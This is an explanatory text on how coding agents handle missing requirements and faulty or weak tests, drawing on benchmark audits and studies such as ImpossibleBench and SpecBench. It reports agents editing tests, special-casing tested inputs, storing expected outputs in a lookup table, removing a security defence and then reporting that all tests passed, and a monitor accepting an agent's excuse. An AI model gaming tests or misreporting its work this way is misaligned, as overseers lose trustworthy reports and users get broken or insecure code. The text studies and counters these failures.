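Suppose the agent working on the refund function discovers at 8 pm that the specification omits the time limit, and its supervisor will be back at 9 am. The default has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and correcting it would take an hour. Guessing would lose 15 minutes on average, while waiting would lose 13 hours, so the agent should guess. Asking before the supervisor left would have been better still, because it would have taken only a minute.

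The result changes when *W* is large. If the agent is unsure which customer records to delete, it should leave them alone until morning and work on something that doesn't depend on the answer. *W* also grows if nobody notices the guess, since the shop might pay out wrong refunds for months. A written record of the guess reduces this part of the cost.

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with a simple model. Let *C*(*t*) be the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depended on the missing fact. Then

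value(*t*) ≤ value(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

because, they assume, the agent can't undo those actions. To test the idea, they gave agents incomplete tasks and supplied the missing fact at a set point in the run. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Missing fact | Never supplied | Supplied 10% of the way | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% |
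| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% |
| Data source, code repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% |
| Rule or limit, code repair | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% |

In the tool-use tasks, an agent that learned the goal late did no better than one that never learned it. In code repair, late answers on all three kinds of fact were still better than no answer. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract, generalised from the tool-use result, that any answer in the second half of a run is worse than none. Late answers probably still helped in code repair because an agent can rewrite code, whereas in the model it can't undo its work. The repair results come from only 18 task variants, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

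Late answers do waste effort. In the repair tasks, the number of useless actions before the answer rose from 0.7 to 10.4. Agents also tend to ask late. In a separate test on simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Questions before the run and a log during it

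This arithmetic is a reason to settle as much as possible while someone is still there to answer, starting with the interfaces (how other software or people call the program, what it accepts and what it returns) and the acceptance criteria (the conditions under which the client will accept the work). An agent can write excellent code and still fail if it guesses either wrong, and it usually can't infer them from good programming practice. The SWE-Clar agents were told to check both before they began, and they did far better than agents without a client. But the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of settling the interfaces from that of settling everything else.

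The evidence for asking before coding is more direct. Li and colleagues compared agents that questioned the client in a separate phase before coding with agents that could keep asking while they wrote the software. Luna passed 49% of the tasks with the separate phase and 26% without it, while Flash passed 39% and 13%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents without a separate phase confused old assumptions with new answers. Those agents also did worse on the questions about requirements, so another possibility is that they started coding too soon and never asked enough.

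However, the agent should inspect the code and data before it asks. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions in the database tasks but took away its access to the database, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. Many gaps become visible only in the data, for instance when seven columns could all be the "overall rating". In Ambig-SWE, too, the Claude Sonnet models read the code first and got about as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. The best order seems to be to read the project, ask, then write code.

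Some gaps will still come to light during the run. For those, the agent can keep an *assumption log*, a file in which it records each decision that the specification left open. An entry for the refund function might look like this:

> The specification sets no deadline for returns, so I refund half the price however late the item comes back. The alternative is to give no refund after a fixed number of days. You can change this in `refund`.

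The supervisor can see in seconds from the agent's log that the 90-day rule is missing, without reading any code. A log helps even when the agent hasn't noticed a gap and so wouldn't know to ask the client about it, because the agent only has to report what it did.

Agents don't yet log their assumptions reliably. Wu built a tool in which a model lists the assumptions in its code. When a developer changes one, the tool rewrites only the affected parts. The best set-up with openly available models had an F1 score of 66 out of 100 for matching a reference list of decisions. Such a log would omit or misdescribe many assumptions, so an empty log doesn't mean the agent made none. Wu also didn't test whether developers who have the list catch more mistakes.

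People may not read the log either. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers preferred to check the code directly and ranked detailed explanations of the changes as the agent's least important feature. But they were working alongside the agent, and checking code directly becomes harder when the agent writes thousands of lines. In a survey described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents write, yet only 20% kept logs of the agents' actions or audited them. People are more likely to read a log of decisions if it is short and starts with the ones that would do the most damage if wrong.

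### Is a complete specification worth writing?

A common objection is that writing a specification with no gaps would take nearly as much work as writing the program. The specification would have to define what happens for every input, which would more or less make it the program, and someone who could write it would hardly need an agent.

The objection is right about truly complete specifications, but an agent doesn't need one. Most decisions in a program either don't matter to the client or have a default that nearly everyone would accept. The specification has to cover the decisions where the default is probably wrong or a mistake would be serious. The "complete requirements" in SWE-Clar left the internal design entirely to the agent and listed about five requirements per task, each with its own conditions and exceptions, for jobs that had cost clients at least $4,000. In *Asking What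 Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues recovered three quarters of the lost success with three questions per bug report. An agent can also write part of the specification itself by expanding a short prompt into a list of features.

The objection that clients often don't know their requirements at the start is harder to answer. GPT-6 Astra compiled the SWE-Clar requirements from the records of real jobs, including the whole conversation. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the original request emerged in the first quarter of the recorded period. The rest came later, in some cases perhaps only after the client had seen part of the software. A client can't settle requirements of that last kind before an unattended run, however good the questions are. Shorter runs would help, because the client could see a working version before the agent had built much on top of a wrong guess.

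## Tests that contradict the specification

Tests can contradict the requirements even when the client has settled all of them. In the refund example, the test-writer counted day 30 as late. An unattended agent that fails such a test has to work out whether the test or the code is wrong.

Much of the evidence on faulty tests comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark. Each task starts from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report or request, along with the code as it stood before a human programmer made the change. The benchmark then runs the tests that came with the programmer's change, plus older tests that check for regressions. The agent sees none of these tests while it works.

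### Kinds of faulty test

Some tests require a name or a design that the specification doesn't mention. One SWE-bench task is to make a diagram tool display type hints, which are notes in Python code about the kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer wrote but the specification doesn't mention. An agent that displays the hints correctly without a function of that name still fails, because the tests stop with an import error before they check anything. This example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

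Other tests check features that the task never mentioned. One task from the mathematics library SymPy is based on a change that fixed three reported problems. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem and then failed on the other two.

A test can also preserve a bug. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* describes tests whose expected output contains typos, so a program that spells the word correctly fails. Sometimes the expected value is wrong, as in the day 30 example.

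How much damage a faulty test does depends on the fault. An agent that can read the tests loses little by adding a function called `get_annotation`, though it may have to compromise a better design to do so. If it copies a typing error from a test, users will see the error. If the specification doesn't mention a feature, the agent has to guess the requirements from a few expected values, which is how the program that halves prices above 6000 cents came about. When the expected value contradicts the specification, no correct program can pass, so the agent has to either write an incorrect program or leave the test failing.

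An agent that can't read the tests and learns only that it has failed is worse off, because it can't discover the missing name or see that an expected value is wrong.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI had already tried to remove such faults from SWE-bench. In 2024, it had engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 as *SWE-bench Verified*. In February 2026, it published an audit of the 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

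At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks and checked features the description did not mention in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited only the tasks that a model kept failing, and over-strict tests are one reason models fail, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. Nobody audited the other 362 tasks. o3 solved them consistently, so their tests can be passed, but they could still be too lenient, which an audit of failures would not reveal.

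An agent that remembers the human solution will do better on an over-strict test than one that solves the problem independently, so passing such a test isn't necessarily a good sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1, so the original change or its release notes were evidently in its training data.

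OpenAI recommended that developers switch to *SWE-bench Pro*, which has longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, Codex agents inspected the repositories and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers examined each task.

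| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks audited | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | o3 did not solve them consistently | automated filter flagged them |
| Found faulty | at least 82 | 200 (agents), 249 (engineers) |
| Share of audited tasks | 59.4% | 70%, 87% |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4%, 34.1% |

OpenAI's summary figure of about 30% for SWE-bench Pro refers to the whole set, so it isn't directly comparable with the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. On the same basis, Pro looks worse than Verified, although comparing the two published figures suggests the opposite.

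In some of the faulty Pro tasks, the main problem was that the tests checked too little, which doesn't cause false fails. These tasks make up 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. The other faulty tasks, 23% to 25% of the benchmark, had over-strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reports a similar figure from an independent audit of the whole set. It rates 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests, some of which required exact class names. Yet the best models pass 80.3% of the benchmark, so they must pass some of the faulty tasks through good guesses or memory.

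OpenAI called tests that check unmentioned features "wide tests" in its February audit and "underspecified prompts" in its July audit. Both names fit because a developer can fix the mismatch either by deleting the test or by adding the requirement to the description, depending on what the client wants.

These faults arise because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the project's maintainers, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. A developer who gives an agent an ordinary project and its existing tests will probably have the same problem.

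### Judging the instruction and the tests separately

The Qwen Team's judge rates how clear an instruction is separately from how well it matches the tests, because a task can fail on either count alone. Some instructions are a few words long or refer to a private Slack discussion that the agent can't open. In other tasks, the tests check something unrelated to the description.

The match between tests and specification is harder to judge than clarity because it depends on what the tests cover. The team improved the judge's verdicts on the match by supplying worked examples and the original human fix. In one set-up, this raised the judge's F1 score on the match from 75 to 81 but lowered its score on clarity from 94 to 91. Developers of new software can't supply a human fix because none exists yet.

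The team also found that poor tasks were much more common among those a model never solved than among those it solved often. Some tasks that seemed hardest were therefore faulty. In training, developers reward the model when the tests pass, so a false fail penalises it for correct work and a false pass rewards it for a wrong solution.

A version of Qwen-Turbo trained on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than one trained on the unfiltered tasks, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. Given OpenAI's audit, the SWE-bench Pro result is noisy, although both versions were tested on the same faulty tasks.

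### Agents that cannot pass honestly

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested what agents do when no correct program can pass the tests in *ImpossibleBench*. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter exercises from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and had a model alter the tests in two ways. In the *one-off* version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a function that should return a count of two has to return three to pass. In the *conflicting* version, the original test remains and a second one requires a different result for the same input.

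For the SWE-bench tasks, the team ran the original human fix against the altered tests and dropped any task where it still passed. They also dropped tasks where the altered tests passed with no change to the code. They didn't check the LiveCodeBench exercises this way because those have no standard solutions.

The agents could read and edit the tests. They could submit up to ten times, and they saw the failures after each failed attempt. They were told to follow the specification, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests. Because the tests contradicted the specification, an agent that followed these instructions could not pass, so the ideal pass rate was zero.

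GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off exercises. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%. More capable models generally passed more tasks, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 passed fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some agents edited the tests despite the instructions. Others left the tests unchanged and wrote code that behaved differently under test conditions.

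The team counts every pass as a violation of the specification, which isn't quite right for the one-off version. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks in the same style and found that 51 of the altered tests checked behaviour the description never specified. An agent can pass such a test without contradicting the description. But these tasks are only 15% of the set, so they can't explain most of GPT-5's passes.

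An agent that violates the specification to pass a test can make software less secure. In one of Biyani and Dvijotham's tasks, the description required a defence against session hijacking. An agent removed the defence because an altered test failed with it in place, and then reported that all tests passed.

The agent's motive is not always clear. In another case, from Zhong and colleagues, the task was to stop Django's database code from relying on outdated option names, but an altered test required the old name to take precedence. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and justified the code as backward compatibility. Another model monitoring for violations accepted this explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

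### Instructions, access and a way to stop

The strict instructions in ImpossibleBench came from a lot of trial and error, and looser ones gave worse results. The table shows how often agents passed tasks with conflicting tests, so lower numbers are better:

| Change | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose to strict instructions, exercises | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% | not given |
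| Loose to strict instructions, SWE-bench | 66% → 54% | not given | 55% → 50% |
| Option to stop and flag, SWE-bench | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% | 50%, much smaller drop |

The loosest instructions were to implement the specification and pass all tests. Deleting the instruction to pass tests didn't solve the problem, and GPT-5 and o3 both stayed above 85% on the exercises. The strict version also told the agent to look for flawed tests, stop if it found one, and not tailor its code to them. This version worked far better on short exercises than in large repositories, so developers should test their wording on tasks as large as their own.

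Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored their performance on those tasks. It was most useful with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests, but it can't stop an agent from writing code that special-cases the tested inputs. Neither measure corrects a wrong test. If the agent can't see that test, a correct program will still fail it, and the developer may throw away good work.

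Averaged over all the models, allowing multiple submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the violation rate on the tasks whose tests contradict the specification from 33% to 38%.

Agents could end a run immediately by submitting a fixed phrase that asked for human intervention. In the repositories, this option sharply lowered the violation rates of GPT-5 and o3 and only slightly reduced their performance on the original tasks.

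The new option probably worked because it let agents follow the strict instructions, which already told them to stop. Before, the scaffold required a fixed number of turns and kept reporting the same failures. That doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.1 benefited so much less. Carlini's compiler agents also worked in a loop with no exit, and long-running agents in general need some way to report that they can't continue honestly.

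### Newer models

Models from 2026 differ widely in how they handle tests that contradict the specification. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven of them 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but also that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed. They counted a run as a violation if the agent edited the test file or its program passed the contradictory test.

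| Model | Runs with a violation | Violations the agent clearly explained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | none to explain |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | none to explain |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 |

Judging by their reasoning, the agents had noticed the conflict in 97% of the runs with a violation. Kimi K3's reports usually explained the faulty test, while Gemini's never did, so Kimi K3's work would still have been fairly safe to use.

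Agents violate the specification partly because their instructions don't establish whether it takes priority over the tests. In one run, DeepSeek concluded that "the tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them", which is wrong but understandable. Ozer and Nti added instructions that the specification takes priority, that the agent should leave a contradictory test failing and explain why, and that such a report is acceptable. All seven models then stopped violating the specification, and in 279 of 280 runs they left the test failing and reported it. The experiment doesn't show which part of the addition mattered. The tasks were also tiny, the kind on which strict wording had worked best in ImpossibleBench.

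Other results suggest that the two Claude models' clean record depends on the set-up. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured violation rates on altered LiveCodeBench exercises of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's cheating rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5% with no special instructions and 20.0% when it was told not to cheat. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

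Agents may behave better when an honest solution is available. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) covers 14 combinations of model and scaffold in small repositories. The scenarios include a disagreement between a test and the code. In 12 runs, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking a shortcut.

For larger repositories, Biyani and Dvijotham report a violation rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench. This is close to GPT-5's 76% on the one-off tasks a year earlier, although the set-ups may differ. Faulty tests are evidently still a problem with newer models, so it is worth looking for them before the agent starts.

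### Finding the conflict before the run

The obvious way to find such conflicts is to ask a model whether the tests agree with the task. When Biyani and Dvijotham did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, the majority of five verdicts was "no conflict" for 39.8% of the altered tasks.

The tool SpecGuard handles the description and the tests separately. One agent writes a precise specification in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It reads the description and the code but not the tests, so a wrong expected value in a test can't influence the specification. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without correcting them. A third matches the translated tests to the specification, and Lean checks whether a program that follows the specification must fail a test.

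| GPT-5.6 Sol on altered tasks | Majority vote | SpecGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conflict | 60.2% | 57.0% |
| Wrongly cleared the task | 39.8% | 8.1% |
| Inconclusive | 0% | 34.9% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 2.3% | 6.0% |

SpecGuard found no more conflicts than the vote did, but it had the advantage of returning "inconclusive" for most of the tasks it couldn't settle, instead of clearing them. A developer who also has a person check the inconclusive tasks will catch about 92% of the conflicts but delay about 24% of the sound tasks.

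SpecGuard produced a proof of the conflict in 51.1% of the altered tasks. Such a proof shows a real conflict only if the translation into Lean is faithful. Biyani and Dvijotham inspected 60 translations used in successful proofs and found 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious.

Of 22 real conflicts that people had reported on GitHub in 2026, SpecGuard identified nine, cleared one and was inconclusive on the other twelve. So it can find conflicts that nobody planted, but it can't yet replace a careful reader.

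### Which one prevails

A developer can use the same separation without formal proofs. Before a long run, a person or a second agent can check the tests as follows:

1. Cover up the expected values and work out each one from the specification alone. Then compare the results with the tests.
2. Where they differ, find the exact sentence in the specification that settles the matter. If it supports the test, the checker made a mistake. If it contradicts the test, the test or that sentence is wrong. If no such sentence exists, the specification has a gap.
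3. List every name, message and format that the tests require word for word. If one appears in neither the specification nor the existing code, add it to the specification or loosen the test.
4. Run the tests on at least two correct programs with different designs. The original fix always passes in SWE-bench, so a single correct program can't reveal that a test is too strict.

The second step needs a safeguard, because a model can easily paraphrase a sentence until it fits. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) includes a useful rule for agents that decide whether a failed test or the specification is at fault. An agent that blames the specification must quote the misleading sentence exactly, and the verdict is void if the specification doesn't contain that sentence. The agent must also run the reference implementation on the failing input before it decides.

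Tests that agents write need the same validation, because the four agents in *SpecGuardBench* (2026) wrote checks that rejected correct programs on 15% to 27% of tasks.

Some conflicts will still turn up during the run, and the agent needs a rule for them. The evidence favours giving the specification priority. The agent should follow the specification, leave the contradictory test unchanged and failing, report the conflict and continue with other work. If the specification doesn't cover the tested behaviour, the test is the best available evidence of what the client wants, so the agent can satisfy it and record the decision in its assumption log.

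The specification's priority over the tests has to be provisional, because the specification can be wrong. Suppose the shop's tests include `refund(8000, 400)` with an expected value of 0, but the written specification gives 4000. An agent that follows the specification will write code that refunds half the price, and will leave the test failing. But the test is right, because the shop accepts no returns after day 90. Deleting the test would remove the only record of this missing rule. If the agent keeps the test and reports the conflict, someone who knows the shop can correct the specification.

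The instruction to the agent can be short:

> If a test contradicts the specification, follow the specification and leave the test as it is. Record the test, the sentence it contradicts and the result you expected, then continue with other work. A run that ends with a justified report of this kind counts as successful.

The harness should list tests reported to contradict the specification separately from ordinary failures. Otherwise, a loop that ends only when every test passes will keep sending the agent back to a test that no correct program can satisfy.

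## Test suites that pass software that does not work

A test suite can also accept a broken program. When it does, nothing looks wrong, and an unattended agent has no reason to keep working. The refund example showed how this can happen when the tests cover only a few inputs. Larger programs can also fail when someone uses two features together, even though each feature passes its own tests.

### Three features in one query

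A database keeps information in tables, and people query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a small company has an `employees` table, which lists each person's name and department number, and a `departments` table, which lists each department's number and name.

| `employees.name` | `employees.dept` |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1 |
| Ben | 1 |
| Cleo | 2 |

| `departments.id` | `departments.name` |
|---|---|
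| 1 | Sales |
| 2 | Support |

In SQL, `SELECT` picks out columns, `JOIN` matches rows from two tables, and `GROUP BY` gathers the rows that share a value so that the database can count them. An agent that is writing a database program has one test for each:

- `SELECT`: list the employees' names (Ana, Ben, Cleo)
- `JOIN`: match each employee to a department (Ana and Ben to Sales, Cleo to Support)
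- `GROUP BY`: count the employees by department number (two in 1, one in 2)

The agent's program passes all three. Then a user asks how many people work in each department, by name:

```
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments ON employees.dept = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
```

The correct result is two employees in Sales and one in Support. But the agent wrote the `GROUP BY` code for queries on a single table, so that code ignores the prefix `departments.` and uses the `name` column in the first table. The query therefore groups by employee name and returns three groups of one person each, with no error message.

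Ignoring the prefix is harmless as long as there is only one table, so no test of `GROUP BY` alone would reveal the mistake.

### More combinations than tests

A program with *n* features needs at least *n* tests to try each one alone, but it has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, and even more groups of three:

| Features | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 34,220 |

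Doubling the number of features doubles the single-feature tests but roughly quadruples the pairs of features. Covering several combinations in one test helps a little. A test that uses five features covers ten pairs and ten groups of three, so a hundred such tests could cover at most 1,000 of the 1,770 pairs in the last row and 1,000 of the 34,220 groups of three. Each combination can also fail for some inputs and work for others.

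Most of these combinations are probably harmless, because the features have nothing to do with each other. The risky ones combine features that share something, as `JOIN` and `GROUP BY` share column names. But the developer can't easily list the risky combinations in advance, because they depend on how the agent builds the program.

### How SpecBench measures the gap

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope with combinations. Each of its 30 tasks requires an agent to build a complete program. The reference implementations range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON, a common text format for data, to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel. Other tasks include a C compiler, a web server and an SQL database.

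The agent gets a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Afterwards, an average of 93 held-out tests check the features in combination. The specification warns the agent that people will use the features together. The reference implementation passes every test, so it is possible to pass both suites.

The measure is a subtraction:

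gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Here are three invented programs for a task with 60 visible and 90 held-out tests:

| Program | Visible | Held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features work, some combinations fail | 60 of 60 (100%) | 63 of 90 (70%) | 30 points |
| Half finished | 30 of 60 (50%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 0 points |
| Lookup table of the visible answers | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 of 90 (0%) | 100 points |

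The gap between the visible and held-out pass rates measures how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality. A half-finished program can have a smaller gap than a more useful one, so the gap has to be read together with the held-out pass rate. In the C compiler task, some agents had a gap of zero because their compilers didn't work at all.

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source scaffold OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code, using one of three search strategies. The first always continued from the latest version. The second also continued from the latest version but kept the one with the best visible score. The third, called AIDE, could branch off from the best version so far.

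### What SpecBench found

In most set-ups, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rates on the held-out tests varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out pass rates was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three strategies.

Gaps tended to be larger for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation. The largest gap was 21 points for reference implementations under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

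However, the R² of this relationship is only 0.21, so size accounts for about a fifth of the variation and the trend is a poor predictor of the gap for a particular project. The larger programs also had far fewer tests for their size. Tasks below 10,000 lines have about one visible test per 100 lines of reference code, while those above 25,000 lines have about one per 840. The experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of sparse testing. In practice the two often go together, because the number of combinations to test grows faster than people write tests.

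Weaker models had larger gaps, though even the strongest models had one. Weaker and stronger models scored almost the same on the visible tests, but the weaker ones passed fewer held-out tests. The paper ranks the models by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which is a rough guide to programming ability.

The typical gap stayed above zero no matter how many times the agent revised its code, and the largest gaps often grew. Only the visible tests guided these revisions, so the search did not directly select for versions in which the features work together.

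Zhao and colleagues tried making the combination tests visible too, while keeping the held-out tests the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task, but it rose by 25 points in the C compiler task and barely changed in several others. They suggest that the extra tests help when an agent is capable of the work but lacks the information, and that some combinations are hard to implement. The database result is somewhat uncertain because that task has only 15 visible and 11 held-out tests, so each held-out test accounts for about nine points.

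### A compiler that stored the answers

In SpecBench's C compiler task, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looks up each input program in this table and produces code that prints the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. AIDE chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. The search strategy was therefore partly responsible for this result, and a developer who keeps whichever version passes the most visible tests could make the same choice.

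Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked separately but not together, or overlooked unusual cases. In the database task, one program had separate code for `SELECT`, `JOIN`, `GROUP BY` and `HAVING` (which filters groups) but no shared record of which columns existed. It passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out tests. A query that grouped by a column from the second table failed, much as in the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo.

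### Accepted solutions under stronger tests

Zhao and colleagues wrote SpecBench for their experiment, so it can't show how often ordinary test suites accept faulty code. Other researchers have studied this by retesting *patches* (changes to a program's code) that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran all of each project's existing tests on the accepted patches from three agents, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human programmer changed. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. A developer can catch these errors by running the whole suite, without writing any new tests.

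Wang and colleagues then had a model write tests to expose differences in behavior between the agent's patch and the human fix, and found differences for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of such studies, they inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 to be wrong and four to be correct, but couldn't decide on the other 51. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are wrong.

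Newer studies search harder for weak spots in the tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write plausible but wrong fixes that the existing tests accept, and then to write tests that reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously accepted patches from 30 agents. In one task, the program has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so it accepted 25 patches that didn't convert a password stored as a number to text.

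Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, used a similar tool, PROBE, and found that in 77% of the 500 tasks, at least one deliberately wrong variant of the human fix passed the tests. PROBE's added tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points. The share of deliberate faults that a test suite detects is its mutation score, which the next section discusses.

PROBE's examples include a combination failure in Django. The function `escape` replaces special characters in text with codes that are safe on a web page. Another function, `urlize`, undoes those codes before it turns web addresses into links. The task was to change the codes. An agent updated `escape` but did not update `urlize`, which still decoded the old codes. The patch passed because the tests checked only the output of `escape`.

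In a sample of 77 tasks with surviving variants, the most common weakness was that the tests covered too few inputs (56%). In other tasks, the tests never ran part of the changed code (20%), checked the result too loosely (17%) or did not account for the program's environment, such as a password already set on the computer (8%).

These studies disagree about how many accepted patches are wrong. The table shows the score of a single agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, under different sets of added tests. It includes *UTBoost* (2025), the first attempt to strengthen SWE-bench's tests in this way, which both of the later teams ran again for comparison:

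| Tests | Tasks the agent solved |
|---|---|
| Original SWE-bench Verified tests | 78.8% |
| With UTBoost's tests | 77.8% or 75.6%, depending on the team |
| With PROBE's tests | 72.4% |
| With SWE-ABS's tests | 62.2% |

Adding tests can only reduce the number of accepted patches, but a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. The expected results in the new tests come from the human fix, so a test may reject a patch that is correct but different. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests and corrected this fault in 53 tasks. Excluding those tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, about 15% of the total. PROBE guards against over-strict tests by rewriting the human fix in ways that don't change its behaviour, such as renaming variables, and discarding any test that then fails.

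PROBE and UTBoost probably each miss many faults. PROBE's tests rejected 329 patches by the ten agents and UTBoost's rejected 129, but only 14 patches failed both sets of tests. Some test suites both accept incorrect patches and reject correct ones. In one task in *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a suite rejected only 66.2% of the incorrect patches and accepted only 49.1% of the correct ones.

Weak tests are as much of a problem in training. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,854 different patches that passed the hidden tests of SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and judged 26.1% of them wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if two models classified it as incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. When two of the researchers checked 15 of these patches by hand, one agreed that ten were wrong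 and the other that twelve were, so the true share may be closer to a fifth. This share excludes incomplete fixes that break nothing. The patches also came from a small model, so a stronger one might do better.

Trying wrong programs on a test suite seems to reveal far more of its weaknesses than reading it does. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), engineers reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and judged insufficient tests to be the main defect in only 34. In one of these, the agent has to build a cache, which stores results for later use, but the tests check only how it handles errors, so a cache that never stores anything passes. When Yu and colleagues applied their method, which tries wrong programs on a suite, to 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is only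 rough.

The engineers discarded 33 of the 34 tasks and wrote almost no new tests. Claude Opus 5 now passes 99.4% of the revised benchmark, but some of the patches that pass may still be incorrect.

False passes are much rarer on short problems with many tests designed to catch wrong solutions, such as programming-contest exercises. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that when 216 accepted repairs of such exercises were submitted to the contest site LeetCode, its full hidden tests rejected only four.

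### Bugs or reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap" and argue that a program with a positive gap has gamed the visible tests. That is clearly true of the compiler that stored its answers, but an agent can also fail a held-out test because it tried to build the whole program and made a mistake. Zhao and colleagues say that the database program with the isolated features was not deliberate reward hacking.

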